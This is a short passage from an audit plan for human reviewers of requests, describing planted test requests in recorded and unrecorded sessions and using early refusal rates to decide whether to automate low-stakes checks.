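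Seeded tests can start at the same time as the log analysis. Most should be placed in unrecorded sessions to limit reactivity, and a few in recorded sessions so that coders can see what happened before a reviewer approved a dangerous request. The promise not to punish reviewers for what observers see must also cover the tests in recorded sessions.

The early results should determine how much of the rest of the audit is necessary. If reviewers refuse 57 of the first 60 planted requests and few of the harmless ones, the company can postpone the recordings and keep testing. If they refuse only 9 of the 60, it can immediately move the low-stakes requests to an automated check and use the recordings to find out what goes wrong with the requests that people still review.
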